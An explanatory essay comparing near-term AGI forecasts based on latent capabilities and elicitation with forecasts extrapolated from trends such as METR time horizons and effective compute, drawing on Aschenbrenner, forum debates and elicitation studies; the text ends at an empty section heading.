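# Near-term AGI forecasts from latent capabilities, compared with forecasts from trends

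## What is being forecast, and the two ways of arguing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Forecasts of its arrival range from September 2026, which has already passed, to the next century. People disagree partly because they define AGI differently and partly because they reason differently. Some forecasters expect AGI within a few years because they think current AI models already have most of the needed ability and developers mainly have to find better ways to draw it out. Others measure how fast AI has improved, in computing power, test scores or the length of the tasks it can finish, and project that trend forward. Forecasters from the two groups may name the same year, but different evidence would prove them wrong.

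### How developers make a language model

Most of the argument concerns large language models, which are programs that take in and produce text in tokens, units about the size of a short word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the several stages of making one. In pre-training, developers feed an enormous collection of text to a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and have it predict each next token. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal from the text but is awkward to use. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because questions often follow one another in texts such as exam papers.

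Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. They may show it examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, in maths and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers rely heavily on such checks to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues found that from January 2025 on, improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Training runs have still kept growing. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI built the model, released in September 2026, on its largest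 training run yet, using more than 100,000 chips.

In AI, "compute" means the calculations a computer performs, or the hardware that performs them. Training compute is used to make the model, and test-time compute is used to produce each answer and grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A developer can therefore get better answers by using more compute to train a better model, or by letting the model write more tokens before it answers.

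A scaffold is ordinary software around a model that gives it tools (such as a web browser or a command line), memory, and a loop in which it plans, acts, checks the result and repeats. A model in a scaffold is an agent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as maths problems whose answers a program can check. The score depends on the model, the scaffold and the compute allowance. High scores do not reliably carry over to practical work, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

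### Three thresholds for AGI

OpenAI's charter, which the software developer Simon Willison dates to April 2018, contains the best-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. A forecaster who considers only desk work will also reach an earlier year than one who includes work on building sites and in kitchens.

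In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) set a far higher bar for their survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They say high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks. The only exception is for aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a juror. They told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

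Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses a narrower test in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), which is whether a system could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He accepts that robotics might take longer, but considers this threshold enough because millions of automated researchers could then solve the remaining problems themselves, perhaps squeezing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Anyone who doubts that feedback loop has much less reason to treat an automated AI researcher as the threshold for AGI.

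The choice of threshold can shift the date by decades. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds of machines beating humans at every task by 2047, but even odds of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Under the loosest thresholds, the date has already passed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried reported. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term once carried legal weight in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft but no longer does, and Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term. Brockman's statement is weak evidence about the stricter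 thresholds, because OpenAI claimed much less that day than an AI that beats humans at every task, more cheaply.

Even people who share a definition of AGI may be forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the first existence of a capable system, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from measurable effects on the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but software spreads faster, so AI need not take as long. Forecasts also depend on which humans AI is compared with, since some definitions require it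 to match a typical worker and others the best professionals in each field.

### Latent capability

A latent capability is an ability that a trained model has but does not show under ordinary use. Elicitation means getting the model to show it with a better prompt, better tools, more thinking time or further training.

Arithmetic is the simplest example. A warehouse holds 17 boxes of 24 pencils and sends 39 pencils back; how many are left? An early language model that had to reply with the number alone had to do the multiplication and the subtraction before writing its first token, and it often got this sort of problem wrong. If it could write "17 × 24 = 408" first, it only had to subtract 39 to get 369. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, measured the difference by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. The same model's accuracy rose from 17.7%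 to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

Current models write out their steps by default, and the gap between answering with and without those steps now shows up on harder problems. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, solved only 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer at once. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Woodruff and colleagues, 2026; "CoT" is chain of thought) tested more broadly, running 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with no written reasoning allowed before the answer. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* gives the result as an even chance of solving problems that take a person three minutes. By then METR, an organisation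 that tests AI agents, had estimated that Opus 4.5 with tools and room to reason had an even chance on tasks of nearly five hours, according to Sarma and colleagues. The tasks differ, so the factor of a hundred between three minutes and five hours is only a rough guide to how much written reasoning helps.

The ability in Kojima's result can fairly be called latent, because the model's weights were the same in both tests. But writing out steps takes extra compute, so some of the improvement came from computation at the time of use. It can also be hard to separate elicitation from teaching. A sentence in the prompt leaves the model unchanged, but weeks of reinforcement learning change its weights, and it is then unclear whether the training uncovered an old skill or built a new one. Much of the case for near-term AGI from latent capabilities depends on which it did.

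### Three meanings of "overhang"

A capability overhang is a gap between what existing models could do and what people see them do or use them for. Writers apply the term to three different gaps.

The most speculative kind of overhang is ability that nobody has yet elicited. The extra arithmetic ability that Kojima found was an overhang of this kind in early 2022, because the model already had it but users did not know how to elicit it. The size of such a gap is hard to measure until somebody closes it.

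Unused thinking time is easier to measure. In 2024 Aschenbrenner described a "test-time compute overhang": GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought at about 100 tokens a minute, whereas millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. Developers have since closed a good part of that gap, but ordinary tests still miss some of what is left. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual benchmark allowance. Scores kept rising well past the usual allowance on FrontierMath (hard mathematics), TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), and rose less on other benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores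 at the large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate progress more as models improve. However, the study let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the main runs, told them whether each answer was correct, which seldom happens in real work.

Latent capability can also mean ability that businesses and individuals do not yet use. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses this sense, defining the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that, among subscribers on the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much model reasoning as the median user. Even among monthly active users of the paid business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried a reasoning model. Heavy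 users may simply have harder problems, and OpenAI, which has a product to sell, itself calls the measure an imperfect proxy.

Low use of AI by businesses is weak evidence about how close AGI is. Models have already shown the abilities that businesses are not using, so wider adoption would not itself make any model more capable. Slow adoption matters for forecasting when AI will change the economy, whereas unelicited ability and unused thinking time matter for forecasting when AGI will first exist. A forecaster who cites slow corporate adoption as a sign of hidden ability in models is confusing these two questions.

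### The two ways of arguing

Proponents of the latent-capability argument hold that training has already given current models most of the knowledge and reasoning that AGI needs, and that the remaining failures come largely from removable limits, such as poor memory, clumsy tools or too little time to think. Aschenbrenner calls removing these limits "unhobbling", and thought in 2024 that the raw intelligence was mostly there. Past fixes often produced large gains for a small fraction of the cost of pre-training, so the next few might come quickly. The forecast depends on a judgement of how many limits remain and how hard each will be to remove. It does not need a measured rate of progress, so there is no curve to check it against from year to year.

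In trend extrapolation, the forecaster picks a quantity with several years of data, fits a curve, decides what value would amount to AGI and reads off the date. One such quantity is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. At 50% success, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to figures cited by Sarma and colleagues. The time needed to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target ÷ present value). Going from five hours to a 40-hour working week takes three doublings, or 21 months, so a forecaster starting from the end of 2025 would predict autumn 2027. If the doubling time falls to four months, as it might if the recent acceleration lasts, the same increase takes a year. The calculation is easy and the data are public, but the curve doesn't show when it will bend.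 The forecaster also has to decide whether an AI that finishes week-long software tasks half the time is AGI and, if not, what task length would qualify.

Many forecasts combine the two ways of arguing. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2027 starts with trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which each grew by about half an order of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Their product is called "effective compute". Aschenbrenner then adds unhobbling, the step that turns a chatbot into something like a remote colleague, and calls it the hardest part to quantify. This addition is legitimate because effective compute doesn't include unhobbling. It would be a mistake to add it to a curve of time horizons, because METR tests finished models inside scaffolds, so the slope already includes seven years of better prompts, tools and post-training. A forecaster who extends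 that curve and then moves the date earlier to account for latent ability may be counting the same gains twice.

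## The argument that current models are nearly there

The case for near-term AGI from latent capability has five premises:

1. Current models already have general ability: they can reason competently about most subjects that people can put into words.
2. When they fail at real work, the cause is mainly a limit that developers can remove, such as missing memory or too little time to think.
3. Developers know how to remove these limits, or will find out without a major scientific discovery.
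4. They will do it within a few years.
5. The resulting system will count as AGI.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of being true. Proponents usually argue at length that models have general ability and say much less about why the remaining fixes should be easy, although most of the disagreement is about the fixes.

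### Aschenbrenner's essay

The best-known version of the argument is Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI*, from June 2024. GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on standard exams but could not do an ordinary office job. Aschenbrenner attributed this mostly to obvious limitations: the model had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, usually answered without reasoning first, could handle only short exchanges and had no information about the user's company.

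Poor memory and missing background make up what Aschenbrenner calls the "onboarding problem". GPT-4 was like a clever new employee five minutes into the first day, who has not yet read the company's documents or met the team but will be useful in a month. He thought developers might give a model the equivalent of that month by putting all the relevant material into a very long prompt. His best evidence came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that could take in more than a million tokens at once. It learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. That is impressive, but a grammar book has already organised the language for a learner, while much of what an employee picks up in the first month is not written down anywhere.

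His next fix was to let models think for longer. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, Aschenbrenner converted tokens into working time:

| Tokens the model can use well | Human working time | Increase over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (GPT-4 in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a working day | 100 times |
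| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

At 240,000 tokens per 40-hour week, one million tokens would last just over four weeks, and "several months" would need about three million or more. This conversion measures only the amount of thinking. A model that goes wrong after ten minutes and never notices gains nothing from the remaining weeks, and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4 tended to go off track or get stuck. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach it to plan, catch its errors and try other approaches.

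To estimate how much the extra thinking would help, Aschenbrenner used a result from the board game Hex. Jones found in 2021 that a Hex-playing model could match one with ten times its training compute if it got about 16 times more compute while playing. By that ratio, 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during use can replace 1 order of magnitude in training. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions adds 4 orders of magnitude during use, which is equivalent to about 3.3 in training (4 ÷ 1.2). Aschenbrenner rounds this down to 3, or 1,000 times more training compute, and compares it very roughly to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By his own figures, raw training compute grew by only 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude between those two models, so the comparison works only if better algorithms count as well.

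The Hex figure may not carry over to office work. Hex has exact rules and a definite winner, so a program can test which moves win, but someone drafting a business plan has no such check. The exchange rate might also get worse over a 10,000-fold increase, and each answer would cost far more to produce. Aschenbrenner offers the number as a rough estimate of what long thinking would be worth if developers could make it work and if language models behaved like Hex players.

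He thought the last fix, letting models use a computer as a person does, was the most straightforward. With all three in place, a company could hire a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins calls, reads shared documents and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He expected its economic effects to arrive suddenly, because fitting a limited chatbot into a company takes a lot of work, whereas a complete remote worker could simply start. It might therefore arrive before companies had finished adapting to the chatbots.

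These fixes don't come with a date. *From GPT-4 to AGI* gets its date of 2027 from the trend in effective compute, which grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Over that period, in the essay's comparison, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. The essay expects another 3 to 6 orders by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and therefore another jump of similar size. The best guess is somewhat ambitious, because it combines about 2 orders from better algorithms with 3 from larger computers, and the essay calls 3 plausible but only 2 very likely. Gains from unhobbling are added on top of this count, so the forecast relies on the trend for the year and on the latent-capability argument for what a model could do by then.

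Aschenbrenner also described how he might be wrong. Developers were running out of internet text, and progress could stall if they found no substitute. Removing the limits might achieve less than he hoped and produce expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. He thought the remote worker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4. But one simple fix that let models think for longer could bring AGI even earlier.

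Two and a half years later, developers have removed or eased much of what he listed. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it has become normal for models to think before answering. Coding agents edit files, run programs and search the web, and the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, describes its author's use of agents that worked for hours or even days on tasks with clear, measurable goals.

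Memory has improved less. Agents keep notes in files and summarise earlier work when the prompt fills up, but doing a job does not normally change the model's weights. One commenter under *AGI is Here* thought this was a design problem that larger models would not solve, and that a much better solution might take six months or six years. The post's author, a programmer, still onboarded the model by hand, with several hundred lines of standing instructions and a prompt of a few hundred words for each job. Aschenbrenner was right that developers could quickly remove the limits on thinking time and computer use, but longer prompts had not solved the onboarding problem.

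### Other routes to the same conclusion

A 2022 version of the argument starts from how little effort AI had needed. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that does a fixed amount of computation for each token. However much it is trained, it cannot divide arbitrarily large numbers in one step, yet it could write stories and working code. If such a restricted design captures so much of what people call intelligence, then intelligence may be simpler than it looked, and better designs should be easy to find. The way the field worked supported the same conclusion, since many advances began as hunches and talented newcomers could contribute something new within months. The accompanying forecast had a median of about 2030 and assumed that better designs would replace the transformer. The argument therefore supports the premise that fixes are easy to find, but not the premise that current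 models already have the ability.

Others argue that a language model could be one part of an agent that also has a separate memory and ways to plan and check its work, and that the agent might reach AGI even if the model itself hardly grew. JARVIS-1, an early example, played the video game Minecraft with limited success. This version of the argument came with no date, since nobody could tell how far the approach would go. Agents of this general kind are now ordinary tools for programmers. But developers have also given the models inside them much more training, so the success of today's agents does not show that better software around the model would have been enough on its own.

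Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, emphasised training in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025). Douglas argued that reinforcement learning had finally given developers an algorithm that reaches expert human performance on tasks with a good feedback loop. At that point the only conclusive evidence came from competitive programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The two expected that within about a year, software agents could do close to a day's work for a junior engineer. In another interview, summarised by the website TubeGraph, Douglas said he expected models to be capable of automating any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028, or at least by the end of the decade. His reasons were that a model can practise such work on a computer and that the data exist, whereas robotics has no comparable supply.

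This forecast does not depend on any hidden ability. It would still come true if developers had to teach a model accounting from nothing, as long as they had enough examples and could tell good work from bad. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Douglas whether this meant a decade of building special training exercises for one skill after another. Douglas answered that developers can pay experts to break a task into graded steps, or spend more on computing instead and let the model try until it succeeds. The second option works only if something can recognise success. Douglas expected AI to do Nobel-winning science before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more steps that somebody can check.

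A more pessimistic version of Patel's worry is that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which might take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) finds no convincing case for a data shortage severe enough to stop AI progress from speeding up, but it does predict that data will slow things down. A delay of a few years would make a forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2028 wrong without refuting the idea that current models are nearly there.

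### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Some people think the general ability in the first premise is itself enough for AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the chatbots of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the property that mattered, which was generality. They found the same property in language models, which could discuss nearly any topic, perform many kinds of task, work with images as well as text, use dozens of languages and learn a new task from a description in the prompt. They conceded that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but thought a system without any such flaws would be a superintelligence, which is a different goal.

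Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, replied that people had been making breathless claims of this kind for decades. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. This history is a good reason to be careful with experts' enthusiasm, but it does not show what the models of 2023 could do.

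Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego made a fuller case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They look for breadth, meaning ability across many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no human has either. Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the article, describes three ascending levels of evidence. These are conversation good enough to pass for human, expert performance such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. The four argue that current models meet the first two. In 2025, other researchers at the university had run a Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations and guess who is human,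 and found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

Johnson quotes Chen's summary that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". The argument is reasonable on its own terms, but the four academics do not count autonomy as part of intelligence, and they consider perfect reliability and instant learning to be commercial demands. A system could therefore have general intelligence by their standard and still be unable to hold down a job. Their conclusion does not show that any system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy.

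*AGI is Here* uses a looser test that its author might have written down in 2018: an AGI should be able to reason about new things, make plans, achieve goals and meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can. After two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the author judged that both had passed, and called the result "minimum viable AGI". The models could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but the author attributed this to the equipment around them and thought a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics would solve the problem. Some commenters disagreed. One was struggling to get a model to extract and reformat sections of books, and another thought the skills that made models good at programming would not carry over to work with poor feedback. The author later described the post as an expression of alarm, not a rigorous argument.

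Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the main objection to these claims in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that proponents confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already granted part of this. When a person passes a law exam, we assume they have a wide range of related skills, but developers may have tuned a model narrowly to that kind of exam. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the model's method works everywhere or only on similar questions.

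*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* article, makes the more basic objection that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. This seems right, and it makes the first premise easier to accept but less useful. Current models are plainly general compared with a chess program, but a forecast depends on whether the abilities they lack are the ones that jobs need.

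The versions of the argument give these dates:

| Version | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence across topics, tasks and languages | Already by 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad and deep ability like that of individual humans | Already by February 2026 |
| *AGI is Here* | Reasoning, planning, pursuing goals, attempting most tasks | February 2026 |
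| *From GPT-4 to AGI* | AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer | 2027 |
| Douglas, as summarised by TubeGraph | AI is capable of automating any white-collar job | 2027–28, or by 2030 |
| The 2022 argument from little effort | AGI | Median about 2030 |
| Language-model agents with added memory | AGI with little growth in the model | None given |

Much of the spread comes from the middle column. Nobody in the first three rows claims that AI can already do every office job.

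### Hidden abilities and missing ones

An ability is missing rather than latent if it requires a new design or a large new training programme. A footnote in *From GPT-4 to AGI* puts the ability to carry out long projects closer to missing. The internet contains very few records of someone's complete thoughts during a month's work, so models have had little chance to learn how such work goes, and Aschenbrenner concluded that they would need a new kind of training. A missing ability can still arrive quickly, but past gains from simple fixes are a poor guide to how long it will take.

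Patel suggests that current models lack continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from experience on the job. Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* summarises Patel's view that this ability is necessary, unsolved and a major bottleneck. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, existing systems would eliminate less than 25% of white-collar employment. Some who disagree with him think that existing systems could displace more than a quarter of current jobs, although many of those displaced would find other work. The disagreement is about how much office work a model can do without learning on the job.

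Human-style learning may have substitutes. One commenter under *AGI is Here* suspected that a weak but workable kind already existed in groups of agents that update their own notes and lists of skills. A model might also turn a manager's criticism into practice exercises and train on them overnight. Patel doubts that this would be flexible enough. His doubt is reasonable for lessons like "this client hates surprises", because it is unclear what the exercise would be or how a program would mark it.

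Tsvi, a researcher who works on reducing existential risk, thinks the missing ability is more fundamental. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate from July 2025, Tsvi argues that people who expect AGI soon see AI performing many new tasks and infer, without enough support, that it will soon perform truly novel ones. The inference holds only if AI's successes have been getting steadily more creative, or if AI can help researchers build a creative system without being creative itself. Tsvi thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and which people mostly have not discovered. For Tsvi, the test for AGI is whether a system can arrive at ideas by itself. A child forms the concept of a chair largely without help and then attaches the word to it, but Tsvi thinks a language model does not form its concepts this way. Models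 also need far more data than people do, and a person with the same knowledge could do much more with it.

Abram, the other debater, gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 but agreed with many of these observations. Abram had found language models excellent at explaining category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but they made basic mistakes as soon as they were asked something not in the textbooks. Their proofs of new theorems often assumed the conclusion without saying so. Abram suspected that some of these failures came from training models to please the user rather than admit they were stuck, which would make the failures easier to fix.

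Abram's main reply to Tsvi was that developers keep finding ways to raise the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates human text can at best match what people write. Training on people's preferences raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on checked answers can raise it further. Models can also infer things that nobody told them. After training only on the inputs and outputs of an unknown Python function, they could sometimes write the function's code. Abram also pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. With changes to their design and repeated passes over the same text, these models reached the level of GPT-2. This shows that the amount of data needed is not fixed, but GPT-2 is a weak model from 2019, and the result doesn't show whether the same methods would work for a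 model as capable as current ones.

The evidence on new problems has changed since that debate. Even Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus acknowledge in *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* that language models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. A model cannot copy a solution that nobody has found. Tsvi could still argue that a proof may combine known ideas without adding a new concept, and that mathematics is unusual because a program can check each step. But that objection is narrower than the one from 2025, which rested partly on AI's failure on new problems. It now mainly concerns work in which nobody can quickly tell a good idea from a bad one.

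### How many fixes remain

AGI has seemed one fix away for years. *A Bear Case*, an essay from March 2025, says that language models appear to have nearly all the pieces they need and to lack only the ability to recognise which of their ideas are good. It says this has looked easy to fix since GPT-3.5, or perhaps GPT-2, but is not. Almost a year later, a commenter under *AGI is Here* placed AGI "one unhobbling away" and expected it within two years. Another commenter thought a crude self-improving agent had just become possible, but had expected one a year earlier and took the delay as a reason to distrust such hunches.

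*A Bear Case* adds an argument from failed elicitation. In early 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, a simple program that put a language model in a loop and told it to pursue a goal. The author argues that this would have brought out real agency if models had even the beginnings of it. The inference is too strong as a general rule, since models also seemed bad at arithmetic before anyone thought to ask them for step-by-step reasoning. Still, the author had a point about the models of 2023. The useful agents that arrived in late 2025 used newer models with far more training, so their success does not show that GPT-4 would have been a capable agent in the right loop.

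*A Bear Case* predicted that reports of AI models producing innovations by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, which is hard to maintain about correct solutions to open problems. It also doubted that longer thinking would lead to mathematics "being solved", and said that if it did, the rest of its predictions might be invalid. Solving some open problems does not meet that condition, so it does not by itself overturn the forecast. The essay's doubt that such progress will spread to work that is hard to check still stands, as does its warning about fixes that merely feel easy.

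An observer at the debate between Tsvi and Abram compared the search for fixes to whack-a-mole. Whenever a critic names a flaw, an optimist can suggest a remedy, but after enough rounds both should expect flaws that nobody has named yet. Abram answered that developers don't need to foresee every problem because they can try again whenever they fail. Abram also argued that they need to fix only the abilities used in AI research, because AI could then help with the others. The first answer is a convincing reason to think developers will succeed, but it doesn't help much with the date. Three unforeseen problems that each took a year to fix, in sequence, would move a forecast from 2027 to 2030. Help from AI could save those years, but this assumes that the unforeseen problems don't affect AI research itself.

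The remaining problems may also be harder than the solved ones. Developers make the fastest progress on abilities they can measure, because they can see at once whether a change helped. Once there is a good test for a weakness, developers work on fixing it. The weaknesses that last tend to be the ones nobody has a good test for, such as difficulty telling which part of a confused situation matters. Forecasters are probably too optimistic if they assume that these will disappear as fast as the weaknesses that benchmarks measured.

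Nobody has a measure of how much unhobbling is left. Aschenbrenner cites estimates that individual techniques produced the same gains on many benchmarks as 5 to 30 times more compute, and he judges the total gain from unhobbling to be roughly comparable to the gains from computing power and algorithms. Those figures suggest that fixes can be valuable, but they don't show how many more are needed, so no result halfway through 2027 would show that the work was behind schedule.

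*From GPT-4 to AGI* also describes the system expected by 2027 in three different ways. It can do the work of an AI researcher, is as smart as a PhD or expert and can work as a colleague, or can automate basically every job that people do remotely. Aschenbrenner settles on the AI researcher near the end, but these are different achievements. Developers have unusually good data and quick tests for AI research, much of which is programming. A remote hospital administrator or sales manager works with people who change their minds, and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. AI could therefore do most of an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027 and still be a poor replacement for either of them.

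## Experiments that draw more from a finished model

Researchers can test how much latent ability a trained model has by leaving the model mostly unchanged, varying its prompt, tools, scaffold or thinking time, and measuring how much its score rises. Large gains over a good current set-up would support the premise that removable limits cause most failures, while small gains would suggest that AGI has to come mainly from further training.

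### Measuring gains in training compute

It is hard to say whether a calculator that adds ten points to a maths score is worth more than a prompt that adds five points to a reading score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

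1. Take a model with training compute C and measure its score, p, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to score p* without the technique.
4. Divide one by the other. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small language model that its developers fine-tuned (trained a little further) to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3 on test questions about facts, maths and dates, even though its training took about 1.5 × 10²² calculations and GPT-3's took about 3.1 × 10²³. A model without tools would therefore need more compute than GPT-3 to match it, so C′/C is more than about 20 (3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10²²). The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

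Toolformer gained much less on other tests. The comparison shows a gain of at least a factor of 7 on general question answering, and Toolformer barely improved on translation even though it had a translation system. Toolformer and GPT-3 also differ in design and training data, so the tools may not account for the whole factor of 20.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed many techniques in this way. Most had a gain above 5 and some were above 20:

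| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out reasoning steps | Above 9 on several benchmarks | None | About 10 times higher |
| Toolformer's tools | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having a trained checker pick the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
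| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Above 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, above 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These figures leave out the researchers' time.

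The gains are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced the techniques instead of running their own experiments, and the researchers who wrote those papers had a reason to choose benchmarks that made their techniques look good. A very high figure can also mean that extra training compute hardly improves scores on that benchmark. For one combination of techniques, a simple fitted curve gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, which shows that the method had failed in that case. The measure doesn't work for tasks that a model can't attempt without a scaffold, such as browsing the web.

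The combined gain from several techniques is also unclear. Multiplying the first three rows of the table gives 9 × 20 × 26, or 4,680, but the techniques overlap. A model that has already worked out the right answer, for example, gains nothing from a checker. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish but had too little data to say how fast. Current models also reason step by step and use tools by default, so applying the 2023 figures to them would count many improvements twice.

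### What METR got out of GPT-4

An early experiment by METR (2024) separated what a developer's post-training added from what outsiders could add afterwards. METR gave several versions of GPT-4 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as fixing a broken server, writing a simple web service or answering questions that required browsing. In METR's most basic scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after more post-training, succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold.

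METR then tried to improve on this with better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. METR had trained that model on nearly 9,000 human ratings. Together these changes raised the score to 38%, but the improvement was not statistically significant, because each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points. OpenAI's post-training had added about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. AutoGPT and another public scaffold did worse than METR's basic one.

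METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to get much more out of a model once its developer has trained it well for agent work. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap between it and the post-trained model. METR also lacked full access to the weights. Six months after the report, OpenAI released o1, which showed that a developer with full access could still improve models a great deal through post-training. (Whether such training reveals an ability or creates it is a separate question.) The result is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders could add in early 2024 than of how much ability was left.

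### Better scaffolds

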